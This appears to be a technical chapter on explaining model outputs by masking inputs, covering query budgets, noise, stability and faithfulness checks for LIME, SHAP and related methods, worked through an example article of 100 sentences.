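A binary search depends on every answer being right. If 3% of answers are wrong at random, the chance that all 55 are right is 19%. A false no usually just adds an unnecessary feature, but a false yes makes the algorithm discard part of the input that it needed, and the remaining features can then never produce a yes.

If the errors are independent, running each query five times and taking the majority answer gives a 99% chance that all 55 decisions are right, but it takes 275 queries. Repetition doesn't help when a masked input is at the cut-off. Showing only sentences 12 and 31 gives log-odds of exactly 0, so with symmetrical noise the answers would be evenly split however many times the explainer repeated the query. Regression is less sensitive to noise because it uses every query to estimate every weight and doesn't choose the next query from a single answer.

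Adaptivity doesn't make a weak signal stronger either, so the earlier minimum of 35 queries for locating sentence 90 still applies.

Adaptive queries also take longer to run, since each has to wait for the previous answer. If a model takes two seconds per query, 55 queries in sequence take almost two minutes. With enough computing capacity, an explainer that chose 1,000 masks in advance could run them in parallel in about two seconds.

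The explainer can compromise between the two by testing 31 evenly spaced points at once instead of one midpoint, which divides the range into 32 parts. For 1,024 features and k = 5, each search then takes two rounds instead of ten. The explainer can also check A while starting the next search.

| Points tested at once | Rounds, at most | Queries, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with separate checks | 55 | 55 |
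| 31 | 11 | 315 |
| 1,023 | 6 | 5,120 |

Coarse-to-fine methods need few rounds. TracLLM can run all the queries at one level in parallel, so it needs about six rounds for 200 passages. But an adaptive search chooses its masks for one particular output. Explaining ten statements in the same answer may therefore take ten searches, while ContextCite can reuse one set of random masks for all of them.

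## Setting a budget and checking that it was enough

If an explainer draws its masks in advance, the user has to decide how many it needs. For the ferry article, the user knows that d = 100 but not how many sentences matter or how noisy the outputs are. A small pilot can measure the noise. Once the user has decided what the explanation must achieve, the earlier results can be used to convert that measurement into a budget.

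### A budget for the ferry article

Suppose the user plans for five driving sentences and wants to find every sentence with a weight of at least 1, which multiplies the odds of the answer by 2.7. The user accepts a 5% chance of error and will recover the support with the Lasso. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Compute the support entropy. Naming five sentences out of 100 takes 26.2 bits, and naming ten would take 44.
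2. Run a pilot of 60 queries. Draw 20 masks with a keep probability of 0.5 and run each twice, then run 20 masks with a keep probability of 0.87 once each. Half the average squared difference between two runs of the same mask estimates the noise variance. Suppose this is 1.0, and the outputs at p = 0.5 have a total variance of 5.75.
3. Choose p. Under the additive model, the outputs at p = 0.87 should have a variance of about 3.1. If the pilot roughly agrees, keep p = 0.5. If the outputs vary at 0.87 but hardly at all at 0.5, the answer probably requires several sentences together, and a higher p is better.
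4. Rule out hopeless budgets. By the bounds given earlier, no method can reliably find any five sentences with weights of 1 in fewer than 45 queries. A user who can afford only 40 should mask whole paragraphs or settle for the strongest sentences.
5. Set T. The Lasso needs about 210 queries if the noise variance is exactly 1. But 20 pairs of runs measure it only roughly, and the upper 95% confidence limit is 1.84. Repeating the calculation with this value gives about 330 queries.
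6. Recover the support. Run 330 masks, fit the Lasso with a penalty of about 0.3, and refit the selected sentences by least squares.
7. Run a second, independent batch of 330 masks and fit it separately. Stop if the two lists match and each fit predicts the other batch's outputs about as well as the noise allows. Otherwise, merge the batches into one of 660, draw 660 more masks and compare again.

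| Number | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Driving sentences to plan for | 5 | judgement |
| Smallest weight to find | 1 | judgement |
| Permitted chance of error | 5% | judgement |
| Pilot size | 60 queries | judgement |
| Support entropy | 26.2 bits | derived |
| Noise variance | 1.0, upper limit 1.84 | measured; the 95% level is judgement |
| Keep probability | 0.5 | derived for an additive model, checked in the pilot |
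| Minimum for any method | 45 queries | derived |
| Lasso budget without a margin | 210 queries | derived, using a normal approximation |
| Lasso budget with a margin of 1.6 | 330 queries | derived from the upper limit on the noise |
| Total, including the pilot and second batch | 720 queries | derived |

The margin would also cover about ten sentences with weights of 1 if the noise variance really were 1.0, but it wouldn't cover both problems at once. It also doesn't cover misfit, which repeated runs of the same mask don't reveal. The user has to estimate misfit from the first batch by measuring prediction errors on masks left out of the fit.

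The pilot and the second batch use more than half of the 720 queries. A user with many similar inputs to explain could run the full check on a sample of them and use 330 queries for each of the rest.

### Repeating with new seeds

Running a second batch is the same as repeating the explanation with a new random seed. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME: Stabilized-LIME for Model Explanation*, used this kind of test to show how much LIME's answers can vary. They trained a random forest on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features and asked LIME to explain one prediction 100 times. Each run used 1,000 samples and selected five features with the Lasso. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order varied. (Gaudel and colleagues gave the name S-LIME to a different method.)

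Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with the *Jaccard index*, the number of features two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. The next table gives the average index over pairs of runs from 20 repetitions. The example with 600 features is a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements taken at each of 24 time points.

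| Features in the list | LIME, 30 features | S-LIME, 30 features | LIME, 600 features | S-LIME, 600 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

LIME always used 1,000 samples, whereas S-LIME could use up to 10,000 with 30 features and 100,000 with 600.

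With 30 features, the top two features in the table were the same in every run, but their order varied. This suggests that the instability came from two features with similar scores swapping places. Karakaya and Ercetin attribute this kind of instability to a budget too small to convey the support entropy, but choosing five features out of 30 takes only 17 bits, or 0.017 bits for each of LIME's 1,000 samples.

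S-LIME's stopping test looks for such ties. The Lasso can add features one at a time, choosing at each step the one whose column has the largest average product with the residuals. Let c₁ and c₂ be the two largest averages and v the variance, from sample to sample, of the difference between the two products. S-LIME accepts the leading feature if

c₁ − c₂ > 1.645 × √(2v/T)

where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence. The factor of 2 appears because a repeated run would have its own random error. If the test fails, S-LIME divides the gap by √(2v/T) to get a score s, and starts again with

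T × (1.645/s)²

samples. For example, if 1,000 samples give a score of 0.8, the next attempt uses about 4,200.

S-LIME needs a maximum budget because no number of samples is enough to rank two exactly tied features. The ferry article would trigger this limit, because sentences 31 and 47 both have a weight of 2. S-LIME would keep adding queries to decide which of them enters first, although both belong to the support. For exact support recovery, the only gap that matters is the one between the weakest driving sentence and the strongest irrelevant one.

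Explanations can also disagree for reasons other than near-ties. Tan and colleagues show two LIME explanations of one image that have a Jaccard index below 0.4 despite using 16,384 samples each. Across their 100 images, the average index for the top 20 segments was about 0.4 at the narrow default width, even with more than 2,000 samples. In an image with 40 segments, two random lists of 20 would share ten segments on average, an index of 0.33, so LIME was barely more consistent than chance. As explained earlier, the regression gave nearly all of those samples a weight close to zero. Changing the weights or how the masks are drawn fixes this with far fewer samples than keeping the same method and adding more.

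### When the runs agree on a wrong answer

If runs with different seeds disagree, random variation is affecting the result. Runs can also agree on a wrong result, because comparing them doesn't reveal an error they all share.

A strong penalty can make runs agree on a wrong answer. Suppose the Lasso penalty for the ferry article is 0.75 instead of 0.3. With 330 queries, more than 95% of runs then return exactly sentences 12, 31 and 47. The Jaccard index between runs is almost 1, but the list omits sentences 68 and 90. The fit also shrinks the weights of the other three from 3, 2 and 2 to about 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. With more queries, the runs would return this wrong list even more consistently.

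*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) found a similar problem with LIME's ridge penalty. Its test case was a smooth curve with one input variable. The sampled points lay exactly on the curve, so there was no noise for a penalty to control. With a narrow neighbourhood, LIME's default penalty of 1 still pulled the slope towards zero and greatly worsened the fit.

They also varied the neighbourhood's width and measured stability and R². As the neighbourhood widened, the coefficients became more stable but the line followed the curve less closely. OptiLIME therefore looks for the widest neighbourhood that reaches an R² the user chooses, such as 0.9. Its search ran LIME about 40 times for each of two patients in a medical dataset, which took at least two minutes per patient. For one of them, reaching 0.9 required such a narrow neighbourhood that the explanation was unstable, so the user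 had to choose between a stable explanation and a close fit.

Errors can also go unnoticed when two features are nearly tied. Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on a five-variable formula, for which the correct order of importance can be calculated. S-LIME gave the same ranking in all 20 runs. The paper gives the expected order as x₃, x₁, x₂, x₄, x₅, but the formula's slope at the test point is 11.3 for x₂ and 10.9 for x₁, so x₂ should come before x₁. Comparing the runs can't show whether S-LIME or the expected order had these two reversed.

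### Predicting the outputs of unseen masks

A second check is to predict the outputs of masks that the fit didn't use, and to score the predictions by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average output)

which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a fit that does no better than always predicting the average, and negative for one that does worse. The masks must be new. A least-squares fit of 100 weights and a constant to 110 outputs of pure noise has an average R² of 0.92 on those same outputs, although it has learned nothing.

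Butler and colleagues scored ProxySPEX and competing methods on 1,000 new masks per input. Their data included questions with 64 to 128 sentences of context, about the size of the ferry article. For 100 features, the 1,000 test queries add 19% to 75% to the number used for fitting, depending on the training budget. That may be reasonable when comparing methods, but it is a lot for a single explanation. In the ferry budget, the second batch is the test set.

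Noise limits the R² that any fit can reach. In the ferry example, the masks account for 4.75 of the total variance of 5.75, so even the true weights would give an R² of only 0.83. If a fit's R² is lower than that, doubling T helps to find the cause. If R² then rises, the fit needed more queries. If it stays at the same level below 0.83, the problem is the additive model or the penalty. The Lasso fit with the penalty of 0.75 would have an R² of about 0.45, which reveals the problem that the seeds did not.

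Refitting the three selected sentences by least squares would raise the score to 0.74, even though the list is still incomplete. Omitting only sentence 90 would lower R² from 0.83 to 0.78. With 100 test masks, R² has a standard error of about 0.03, so this difference could easily be due to chance. With 330 masks, the standard error is about 0.017, and the omission would usually be detectable.

R² limits how large a missing weight can be. With independent masks, omitting a feature of weight w adds at least p(1 − p)w² to the average squared error. When p = 0.5, an error that exceeds the noise variance by less than 0.25 therefore rules out any missing weight of 1 or more. R² gives no similar protection against including irrelevant features. An irrelevant sentence with a fitted weight of 0.1 lowers R² by less than 0.001, so choosing the penalty that predicts best, as Butler and colleagues did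 for the Lasso, tends to leave some irrelevant features in the list.

The score also depends on which masks the test uses. Butler and colleagues note that SHAP had a negative R² in the earlier SPEX experiments. Those tests used masks that showed about half the features, whereas Shapley values give most weight to masks that show or hide nearly all of them. A low score on those half-hidden inputs doesn't mean the Shapley values were wrong.

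### Hiding the listed features

The explainer can also test the list directly. For the ferry article, hiding the five listed sentences should lower the log-odds from 4 to −5, and showing only those five should keep the log-odds at 4. If the model still gives the same answer with the listed sentences hidden, the list probably omits a copy of a fact or another source of support.

Butler and colleagues used a version of this test to compare methods. They used each fitted model to choose the r features whose removal should change the output most, then removed those features and measured the change as a fraction of the original output. ProxySPEX's choices changed the output over 20% more than the Lasso's. With the same masks, SPEX did better than the Lasso only on film reviews.

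This test can't detect irrelevant features in the list, since a list of all 100 sentences would pass. It is also poor at detecting when the list omits a feature with a small effect. If sentence 90 is missing from the list, hiding the listed sentences gives log-odds of −4 instead of −5, a difference no larger than the standard deviation of the noise. The explainer would have to repeat the query about ten times to detect that difference clearly.

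### Planting features with known answers

None of these checks compares the list with the truth, which is unknown for a real model. The easiest way to create a case where the truth is known is to simulate the outputs. Before using any of the 330 queries, the explainer can draw the masks, choose five sentences at random, give each a weight of 1, add noise with a variance of 1.84 to the simulated outputs and run the Lasso. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how often the Lasso finds exactly the right five with the planned budget. Karakaya and Ercetin's experiment with 12 features was a simulation of this kind. Such simulations test the masks and the recovery method, but they can't test whether the real model is additive, because the simulated outputs follow the additive model by construction.

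The explainer can also add the effect of an artificial feature to real outputs. It tosses a coin for each mask, adds 1 to the output if the coin lands heads, and includes the tosses in the fit as a 101st column. The Lasso should select this column because it has a real effect on the modified outputs. Repeating this with new coin tosses estimates how often the Lasso detects a weight of 1 despite the actual noise and misfit. Adding columns that have no effect estimates how often it selects an irrelevant feature. These checks need no extra queries, but they don't test for features that act together.

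Larger tests use whole models with known answers. *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (2021) generated 2,000 formulas that varied in their number of features, interactions and unused variables. Explanations became less accurate as features and interactions increased. SHAP was the most accurate overall, but it successfully explained 91% of the formulas and LIME only 39%, so their scores cover different sets of formulas.

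Many benchmarks instead train a model on data with a planted relationship. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) built datasets with known distributions, which makes it feasible to compute the conditional averages behind the true Shapley values. Other benchmarks treat the features that determine the label as the correct explanation. *AttributionLab* (2023) objects that a trained network may not use those features, so it uses specially built networks. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) shows two trained networks whose behaviour disagreed with the importance scores taken from the data generator, so scoring against those would penalise an explainer that described either network correctly.

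This complicates the results of *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification* (2021), which tested SHAP and LIME on generated datasets. SHAP scored between 26% and 49% higher than LIME on average, and both did worse as the rules behind the data became more complex. But the classifiers also became less accurate, so some of the decline may have come from models that never learned the rules. The tests also used TreeSHAP, which reads the structure of decision trees, so they provide little evidence about how many masked queries KernelSHAP needs.

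Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol in which Bastings and colleagues insert a known shortcut into the training text, such as a word that gives away the label, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and only then check whether the explanation ranks it near the top. A method that finds one conspicuous word may still miss some of five sentences that affect the output to different degrees.

### Signs of failure

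Together, the checks can often identify what went wrong, and adding queries is the right response to only some of the problems.

| Sign | Likely cause | Do more queries help? |
|---|---|---|
| Lists differ between batches, and R² on new masks rises when T doubles | Too few queries | Yes |
| Two features keep swapping places at the end of the list | A near-tie | Slowly, in proportion to the inverse square of the gap; otherwise report both |
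| Lists agree, but R² is low and improves with a weaker penalty | Too strong a penalty | No; weaken the penalty and refit |
| R² levels off below the noise limit, even with all features in the fit | Misfit from features that act together | Not for an additive model; fit interactions or change the output scale |
| Hiding listed features one at a time does little, but hiding them together changes the answer | Redundant features | No; hide the copies as a group |
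| The list changes with the baseline or p, or masked inputs produce unrelated answers | Masks unlike the training data | No; change the baseline or hide less |
| The list keeps growing as T rises, and R² improves a little with each feature | No sparse explanation | They improve the weights but don't produce a short list; use coarser features |

Misfit and the absence of a sparse explanation are easy to confuse, because in both cases a fit with only a few features predicts poorly. An unpenalized fit to all the features can distinguish them. In the earlier case where the other 95 sentences each have a weight of 0.3 or −0.3, the five strong sentences alone would give an R² of 0.60, while the noise limit would be 0.87. A least-squares fit of all 100 weights to 660 queries would reach about 0.85, which would show that the missing variance came from many small effects. If interactions had caused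 the gap, the full additive fit would also have stayed near 0.60.

Unfamiliar masks are the hardest problem to detect, because the new batch and the test masks produce inputs just as unusual for the model as those in the fit. All the scores can be high while the explanation describes only how the model behaves on damaged inputs. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Slack and colleagues, who exploited this by building models that discriminated on realistic data but behaved differently on the inputs LIME and KernelSHAP generate, so the explanations looked harmless. Repeating the test with a more natural baseline, or with masks that hide very little, gives some protection.

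### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that report feature attributions, though they don't present it as an agreed standard. If both batches returned the five driving sentences, the completed checklist for the ferry article might look like this.

| Item | Entry for the ferry article |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Name and version of the language model; log-odds of its original answer |
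| Features | 100 sentences, with signed weights |
| Baseline | Hidden sentences deleted and the rest joined up |
| Distribution of masks | Each sentence shown independently with probability 0.5 |
| Sampling design and budget | Pilot of 60 queries, then two batches of 330 |
| Formal properties | Weights need not add up to the difference between the full and empty outputs |
| Randomness and uncertainty | Both seeds; noise variance 1.0; standard error of about 0.08 per weight after refitting on 660 queries |
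| Sanity check | Not possible without access to the model's weights or training |
| Faithfulness and stability | R² of 0.83 on new masks, against a noise limit of 0.83; Jaccard index of 1 between batches |
| Known failure modes | Deletion can change what a pronoun refers to; the additive fit divides credit among duplicated facts |

The sanity check in the checklist is to replace the model's weights with random numbers, or retrain it on shuffled labels, and confirm that the explanation changes. An explainer with access only to outputs can do neither, but it can shuffle the recorded outputs among the masks and fit them again, which should give an empty or nearly empty list of features. This tests whether the recovery method finds features in noise, but not whether the explanation depends on what the model learned.

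The checklist asks for at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. Sarpong and Commey advise using several, citing research by Tomsett and colleagues that found common faithfulness measures often rank methods differently. Reporting the smallest weight the budget was designed to find would also help, though the checklist doesn't request it. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a sentence is missing from the list because it has no effect or because 330 queries were too few to detect it.

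A second explanation method may give a different list for the same input. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking first that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their baselines and their ways of hiding features. The next step is to rerun each method with a larger budget and compare its two results, to see how much of the difference is sampling error. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement between the methods.
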